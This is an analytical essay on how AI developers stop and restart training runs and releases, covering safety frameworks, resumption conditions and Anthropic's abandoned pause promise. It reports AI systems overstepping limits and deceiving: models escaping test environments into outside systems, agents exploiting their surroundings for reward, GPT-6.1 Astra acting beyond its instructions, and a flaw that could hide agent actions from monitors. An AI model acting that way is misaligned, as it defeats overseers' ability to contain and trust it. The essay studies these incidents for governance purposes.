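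Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI has since given more people the power to halt a run. On-call teams are expected to pause a run if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Under the September guidelines, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run. Those leaders can also block a restart, because a run can't continue without an acceptable safety case.

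Letting any one reviewer veto a restart catches more flaws but also blocks more sound restarts. Suppose three reviewers each miss a serious flaw one time in five, and each objects needlessly to one sound restart in ten. If they judge independently, all three miss the flaw only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but at least one of them objects to 27% of sound restarts (1 − 0.9³). The 0.8% is optimistic, because people who read the same document tend to miss the same things. Blocking a quarter of sound restarts for a few days is tolerable after a serious incident, but in routine work staff would soon look for ways around the reviewers.

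### Channels for dissent

An employee who thinks a restart is a mistake needs a way to object without going through the person who ordered it. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect people who report and to update the board every quarter. It also shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so they know enough to object.

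This channel is for breaches, so an employee who believes that a restart follows the policy but is still dangerous has nothing to report through it. That person has to rely on the internal feedback that executives pass to the board and the Trust with each risk report. OpenAI's dissent report suits this case better, because its author is supposed to criticise the decision itself.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October dispute its claim that they mishandled sensitive information, and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

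Outsiders can't tell from the public record who is right. The dispute still matters for restarts, because METR is one of the groups reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, and a reviewer learns less when staff are unsure what they may tell it. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by listing in advance what employees may share with a named evaluator and whom to ask when in doubt.

### Stopping part of a system

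Cutting the agent off completely is the only halt the insurer has planned. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents and sorted the ways of limiting a released model into five groups. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

| Measure | The insurer's version | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Only staff can send the agent requests | Verified identities, and a list of people who must keep access |
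| Restrict frequency | The agent handles 2,000 tasks a week | A cap that someone can change quickly, and staff for the other 18,000 |
| Restrict abilities | The agent can't edit beneficiaries | Separate permissions for each field |
| Restrict uses | The agent can't touch a policy with an open claim | A way to recognise those policies |
| Shut down | Staff take over everything | Trained staff, and a switch that works |

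A partial halt is less disruptive, but the insurer can choose the right one only if it knows where the fault is. If all five unauthorised changes involved beneficiaries, removing the system's permission to change beneficiaries might be enough. On Monday morning nobody has checked this yet, so it makes sense to stop everything and then restore the parts that prove unaffected.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a partial halt would fail. Attackers find a way around a model's filters, and the developer considers keeping the service open only to a short list of trusted customers. It decides against this because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

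They also worry that complete shutdowns will become harder. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. Shutting down a model that runs inside a hospital's software could lead to deaths. Developers therefore need contracts that allow them to restrict a model, and customers need a backup.

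Developers now build partial halts into their products. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), if OpenAI's monitoring flags a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action, but a task running through another company's software stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

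The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to "maintain the ability" to switch off, slow down or suspend their models. It had not become law by August, when Representative Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The word "maintain" matters because a switch that nobody tests may not work when someone needs it. The insurer tests its own switch on a quiet Sunday each month, when an auditor enters five dummy failures and times how long the agent keeps its access.

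### The halts of 2026

O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models already on sale, but most of the halts in 2026 stopped training or internal use. To compare these halts, it helps to ask whether anyone had written down the condition for halting beforehand, what evidence showed that it had been met, what was stopped, and what the company showed before resuming.

| Halt | Written condition | Evidence | What stopped | Before resuming |
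|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | None cited | A break-in at another company | Risky research runs; some training, for two weeks | New isolation rules |
| OpenAI, 7 August | The Critical level | Tests and expert opinion | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Compliance with those rules |
| Anthropic, summer | None cited | Two incidents during tests | Training of unreleased models | New controls |
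| OpenAI, 20 September | An assumption in a safety case | A model in training reached the internet | One run, then most work with the top models | A repair and attempted break-outs |
| OpenAI, 28 September | An unspecified "bar" | Deception and overreach in tests | One release | Not applicable |

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The public learned of that pause on 18 August,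 after it had ended.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and sometimes received rewards for it. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to stop any run that rewarded such behaviour, it might have halted the training before the breach.

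OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased research model that played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). Permanently deactivating a model is the simplest way to end a halt because it removes the need for a resumption condition.

Also in July, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a long-running model after pausing its use over safety and alignment failures. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring had revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. Passing those tests again would have been poor evidence that the problem was gone, so bringing the model back under close monitoring was sensible.

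#### Astra and the largest training run

The halt of 7 August came closest to using a framework as intended. The framework defined a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model could reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical and announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

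OpenAI paused only those activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. This was narrower than the headlines suggested, and narrower than Forlini's description of the framework as a commitment to pause development at this level. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that many workloads were still waiting and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. That order makes sense because stopping safety research delays the evidence needed to end the halt.

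OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it wanted to learn from smaller runs how the models behaved, how well aligned they were, and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Neither announcement included a threshold that the alignment evidence had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

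OpenAI published test results for Astra before releasing it. In one test based on the July incident, models were given very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even if Astra made no attempts in, say, 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a model that recognised the test would also hold back. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol, which left the filters to catch the other 8.5%.

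Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released the model on that basis.

#### Anthropic's argument and Anthropic's pause

In its second risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models wasn't required as long as it followed the report's safeguards, as Axios recounts. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

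If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when the report came out. That wouldn't contradict the words "not required", which may accurately describe Anthropic's policy. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, though the same policy commits it to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. But readers who took "not required" to mean that no pause was under way may have been wrong.

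Anthropic attributed part of the problem to what it called motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that they work. Anthropic also arranged for METR to review the incidents, with details to follow.

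Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's pause. Axios reports that she sees pacing as giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, not as imposing a fixed delay. The two views are compatible if the bars are public. If they are not, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom is probably right that the length of a pause will depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify internally.

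#### The September halt

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the public internet, although it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. According to the company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The safety case no longer held once the first assumption proved false.

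OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. OpenAI had a written assumption, a working monitor and a planned response, but a person still had to stop the run.

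The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and "performed additional red-teaming of the system", meaning that testers would attack it. The company announced these conditions while the halt was still in force, which was an improvement on July because outsiders could check the restart against them.

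OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. During those eleven days, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and another in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

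A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups did not verify this. The finding matters because the September safety case depended on monitoring to detect whatever got past the other barriers.

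#### A cancelled release

On 28 September, with that pause still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model at all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

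According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. The fault was closely related to this selling point, since a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to persist when the obstacle is a rule. Beaumont reports that OpenAI wanted to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Cancelling a nearly finished product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that the safety team had real influence. But "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify the standard, so a later model could pass because it improved or because the standard changed.

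By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. It had also barred models in training from the internet, repaired the flaws its agents found, and introduced Control Room, its central system for stopping a model's output. These changes limit the damage a deceptive model can do, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 is less deceptive than GPT-6.1. The most useful evidence on that question would be the results of running the same deception tests on both models, with a pass mark set in advance.

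Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November, will raise the same problem when it ends.

### Writing a resumption condition

The insurer's first draft reads:

> We will restore access once we are satisfied that the problem has been fixed.

By Friday, the head of operations is satisfied and the head of data protection isn't.

A better condition specifies a result. OpenAI's September condition required more red-teaming, and OpenAI could have met it even if the testers had broken out every time. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, but finding flaws suggests that more remain. Two independent teams can help estimate how many. If one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, then the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and since the teams have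 found 14 different ones, about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. A developer could require the estimate of remaining flaws to fall below one before it restarts the system.

The insurer has to decide how many clean tasks are enough, and this depends on how strong the evidence for halting was. Five failures over a full week put the chance of a fivefold rise in the failure rate at 9.6%. The insurer wants to bring it back to 2%, the starting suspicion behind its weekly trigger. Its auditors, who catch four in five failures, would expect to find 4 failures in 10,000 tasks if the rate had risen fivefold and 0.8 if it hadn't. A run of n tasks in which they find nothing therefore multiplies the odds of a rise by

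e^(−0.00032 × n)

The insurer needs about 5,200 tasks, just under two days' work, to get back to 2%. It could get below its halting point of 5% with 2,200, but it would then be restarting an agent it had more reason to suspect, and four failures in a week would be enough to justify another halt.

If the five failures had all occurred by Tuesday night, the chance of a fivefold rise would have been 91%, and the insurer would need about 19,400 clean tasks, or almost a week's work. A fixed two-day trial would then be far too short.

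One failure shouldn't end the trial, because even an agent that is no worse than before has about a one in three chance of a detected failure in 5,200 tasks. Each detected failure multiplies the odds that the failure rate has risen by a factor of five, and it takes about 5,000 more tasks without another to reverse that. An unchanged agent averages 0.4 detected failures per 5,000 tasks and soon qualifies, while an agent with the higher rate averages two and gets further from qualifying the longer the trial lasts.

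This assumes that nobody has found a cause. If the insurer finds one and changes the agent, the safety case is void, and the changed agent needs a new trial of 37,500 tasks.

Someone also has to judge whether the evidence meets the condition. OpenAI and Anthropic made that judgement themselves in 2026. The strictest option O'Brien and colleagues list is a moratorium, which keeps a model off the market until an independent review approves its return. A full review could take months, which gives a developer a reason to avoid halting. A reasonable compromise is to have an outsider confirm only that the problem behind the halt has been fixed. METR and Redwood could have checked OpenAI's patches much faster than they could assess all its safeguards.

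A system can be restarted in stages. OpenAI clears one workload at a time and tries small runs before the largest, which limits the damage if the repair is incomplete. Small runs are weaker evidence about problems that appear only at full scale, so monitoring should be closest when the large run begins. At the insurer, the agent will start with addresses and phone numbers, where mistakes are easier to reverse, and return to beneficiaries a week later.

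The condition may also never be met. Without a deadline, a halt tends to last until people tire of it, and then the agent comes back because everyone wants it back. The insurer picks 5 July, when its safety case expires anyway. By then it will have spent up to £150,000 on overtime, and in the fifth week somebody is bound to suggest that the condition was too strict. The second draft therefore forbids relaxing it during a halt:

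> The agent regains access after completing 5,200 tasks in which an auditor checks every change before the agent saves it. Each unauthorised change the auditors find adds 5,000 tasks. If anyone alters the agent, it must instead complete a trial of 37,500 tasks in which the auditors find no unauthorised change. The head of data protection decides whether the agent has qualified. For the first week after it qualifies, it may edit only addresses and phone numbers. If it has not qualified by 5 July, we retire it. Nobody may relax these terms while the agent is suspended.

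## Promising in advance to stop, and keeping the promise

The insurer has promised not to relax its restart terms during a suspension. Keeping the promise costs £25,000 a week in overtime, and the head of operations sees the bill every Friday. The promise guards against a wrongful payout that may never happen. An AI developer that stops a training run has the same problem on a larger scale, because the loss from stopping is immediate and certain, while people can dispute how likely the harm is.

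A company that sets its stopping criteria early does so before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. But the people who write the criteria know less than the people who will have to apply them. Much of the argument about such promises is over whether avoiding that pressure matters more than having that knowledge.

### Finishing what one has started

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline company. One group read that they had invested $10 million in a plane that radar couldn't detect, and that the project was 90% complete when a rival company began selling a faster and more economical one. Of these 48 people, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last tenth of the money. A second group read that they had spent nothing so far, and that an employee had suggested using their last $1 million to develop the same plane, with the rival's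 better plane already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed, although both groups were deciding whether to spend about $1 million on an inferior plane.

Later studies found weaker or different effects. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, pointed out that the first group had both spent a lot and nearly finished. When they varied the two separately, people were more willing to continue if they were close to the end, but not if they had already spent more. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, found only a small, inconsistent effect of past costs in a treasure-hunting game. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked about 6,300 people a related question and found them somewhat more willing to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they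 had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

So the tendency exists, but it is probably much weaker than the 85% and 17% figures suggest, and having nearly finished may matter more than having spent a lot. If so, a developer will find it hardest to stop near the end of a training run. Finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible because little spending remains. But finishing a dangerous model also means taking on its risks, and the model is usually most capable at the end of training.

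### The Seoul promise

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and METR counts four more that joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

That sounds absolute, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments carry no penalty. The companies then wrote halting clauses of their own, and most of these leave considerable room for judgement. The table uses the editions that METR collected in December 2025, except for Anthropic's, which is from July 2026:

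| Developer | When it would stop | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It halts development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive can accept the risk that remains |
| Google DeepMind | It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Security can count as adequate if it matches that of similar models |
| Meta | It stops developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, if it can't reduce the risk | A model that only matches a rival's may not count |
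| Microsoft | It pauses development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk | Microsoft decides what is sufficient |
| G42 | It restricts deployment if safeguards fall short, and pauses development if security does | G42 judges whether they fall short |
| Amazon | It doesn't deploy a model past a threshold without safeguards | The clause doesn't cover development |
| xAI | It deploys a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | A model that is dishonest 49% of the time passes |
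| Magic | It halts development if a model's coding score passes a set level before the company's danger tests are ready | The halt can end once the tests exist |
| Anthropic | It delays "highly capable" models in two situations that depend on competitors | Anthropic judges what its competitors are doing |

Magic's clause is unusual because it requires the company to stop if it has no way of finding out whether a model is dangerous, even if nobody has decided that it is. That condition is easy to check. xAI's clause is also easy to check, but its honesty limit is so loose that meeting it is hardly reassuring. Meta and Google DeepMind partly measure themselves against other developers, so standards could slip across the industry without any developer breaking its own rule.

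OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has had the hardest test so far, because OpenAI was rewriting it during the pauses of August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. A new version might well be stricter, but this is an awkward time to write one, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is responding to new evidence or to the burden of following its old rule. For this reason, the insurer forbids relaxing its terms during a halt. OpenAI labeled Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing levels, so it didn't use the rewrite to avoid the label.

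### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve developers' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 weighted criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. The researchers scored each developer on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

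Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI, which conducted the study, had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A developer that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 51%, so developers could close much of the gap by adopting what their competitors have already written.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI lost marks because its clause doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's clause was firmer about training than about deployment. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Microsoft was in the lower group, although its clause looks much firmer. METR had counted Microsoft among the six companies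 with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but it recorded only whether a clause existed, not how binding it was.

Most of the twelve did better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead. Nine scored at least 50% on this measure, which covers who decides and on what basis. They are much clearer about who decides than about what would lead that person to stop.

The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may do better or worse in practice. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. On cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 exceeded the capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The study also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

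### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If the company's ability to build models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI.

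The October 2024 revision replaced preset tests with an argued case. It kept the promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but widened the exception. The company could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before the promise was first due to take effect. It had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this commitment when defending the policy against a critic who thought its conditions for pausing were unclear. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment, explaining that capability thresholds don't come in neat groups. On 14 May, it stopped requiring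 its ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days later.

Both explanations are plausible, and the second may be right, since few employees could steal a model. But anyone relying on the 2023 version would have seen the company drop its rule about preparing for the next level less than two months before it reached the current one.

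The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by hostile states, which the old policy had pointed towards, is now a recommendation for the industry. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors didn't match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them mainly if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

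### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
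| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two rows that require delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research would trigger neither.

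They also require a lot of evidence. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90% sure that each can make a strong argument for safety. If those judgements are independent, Anthropic can be only 66% (0.9⁴) sure that all four can, which is hardly strong evidence. One careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay. In the first situation, the duty also depends on having a lead, which shrinks during the delay.

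In an April 2026 clarification, Anthropic promised to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The promise leaves a pause possible, but nobody outside the company can predict when one would happen.

### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks a promise made in ignorance can do harm. He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build hard-to-evade filters against weapons questions. He thinks it worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable and everyone in the company knew that its leaders had set it. But at the next level, he saw no way to resist state-backed attackers in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much by other means. Anthropic notes that RAND, a research organisation, considers its own highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

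A bad target also takes effort away from other work. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have helped against many more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky worries most about honesty. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a costly pause, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. The new policy lets the company report a high risk without automatically having to pause.

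Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says a voluntary pause was never a core aim. The aims were to make companies build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to reach a shared understanding of the risks. METR's proposal even suggested an exception for companies whose rivals were racing ahead, as long as they openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe.

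Jared Kaplan made a simpler argument to *Time*, quoted by Mowshowitz, which was that stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't help anyone.

### The case against

Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to, and he praises the company for announcing the change before it needed to use it. Others object that people had acted on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says the company and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

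If those people had known that Anthropic would reconsider the promise once keeping it hurt the company, some might have chosen differently. A promise to stop is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do when stopping would hurt it. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, outsiders learn very little from it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" and say it "intends" to do things instead.

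Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, accepts part of this. Thomas says that the company and many of its staff showed poor judgement in presenting the early commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be. Thomas disputes the claim about regulation, since the commitments were meant to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

Chris Painter of METR also warned that without a fixed threshold at which people stop and look, danger could increase gradually, with no single step large enough to cause alarm.

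The dispute became more public in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the decision to drop the pause promise. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done.

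#### What the pauses of 2026 add

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Since then, Anthropic has paused some training and, later, general releases of new advanced models. It is debatable whether these pauses are long or costly enough to meet his condition, but they show that the company will sometimes stop without a promise that forces it to. They are weaker evidence that a promise to pause was unnecessary, because nobody outside the company could have said in advance what would lead to the pauses or how long they would last.

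Karnofsky and the critics may each be right about a different kind of promise. A rule written in advance can be wrong because its writers knew too little. This is the bigger problem for a rule written in 2023 about the security against states needed for abilities that no model yet had. When a company can already define and count an event, such as a model in training reaching the internet, the bigger problem is that people deciding at the time may choose wrongly because they want to continue. Anthropic could have kept firm promises about such events while giving up the others.

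#### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and become more open. They prefer the third, and value the new risk reports because they cover internal models and explain decisions to proceed.

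They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. A risk report that finds a high risk and justifies going ahead will get much less attention than a pause would. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have made regardless of competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

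The list leaves out a fourth option, a promise to stop for a short, fixed time. A developer could promise that if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, it would stop for 30 days, publish the evidence and then decide whether to resume. This would give outsiders a clear warning, and the pause would be short enough for a company to keep its promise, though it wouldn't protect the world from a reckless competitor.

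### Making a promise harder to break

#### The cost of changing it

Karnofsky first pushed for version 3.0 a year before it appeared, so changing Anthropic's policy was hard. But most of that effort took place inside the company, and outsiders get no advance notice because Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

If a company had to give 90 days' public notice before loosening a rule, it couldn't rewrite the rule to escape a halt like those of 2026, which lasted days or weeks. Stricter rules could apply at once. But the company might have to follow a mistaken rule for the full 90 days, so it would need a quick way to fix obvious errors that doesn't depend on its own judgement.

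#### Outside approval and published reasons

Anthropic could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over weaker terms. The Trust already has to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would use its powers firmly, given who sits on it and what Anthropic has done so far. A reviewer would be more independent if several developers paid it jointly and none of them could dismiss it alone.

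Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. Without a list of changes and reasons, readers can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a list and usually gives reasons, but version 3.0 of its policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and dropped references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The removal may have made no difference, but if Anthropic had published its reason, readers could have checked that reason against what happened.

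#### What the law can punish

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models.

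These penalties are small next to the cost of a long halt. A developer that would lose $5 billion by stopping would have to commit 5,000 violations in California before the fines matched that loss. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, still less than the loss. Publicity may deter companies more than the fines do, since breaking the law looks worse than revising a policy. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework in California.

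Whether a promise is legally enforceable also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and says that its better-known policy is voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is likewise separate from its Preparedness Framework, and uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident". A company can therefore put its boldest promises in a document that isn't legally enforceable, so anyone relying on a halting clause should check where it appears.

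Punishing companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every large developer to have a minimum halting clause that names a person who can stop a system and sets a deadline for doing so. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

#### Promising together

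If the main objection to stopping is that competitors would carry on, developers could agree to stop together. Say a developer would lose $5 billion by halting alone. If its rival also halted, each would lose only $1 billion in delayed sales, and each would avoid an expected loss of $3 billion from an accident, for a net gain of $2 billion. If p is the probability that the rival halts too, halting is worthwhile when

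2p > 5(1 − p)

so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%. Inspections that show whether the rival has really stopped make it easier to be that sure.

But the developer might also profit by carrying on while its rival stopped. If it would gain g billion dollars that way, it needs

p > 5 / (7 − g)

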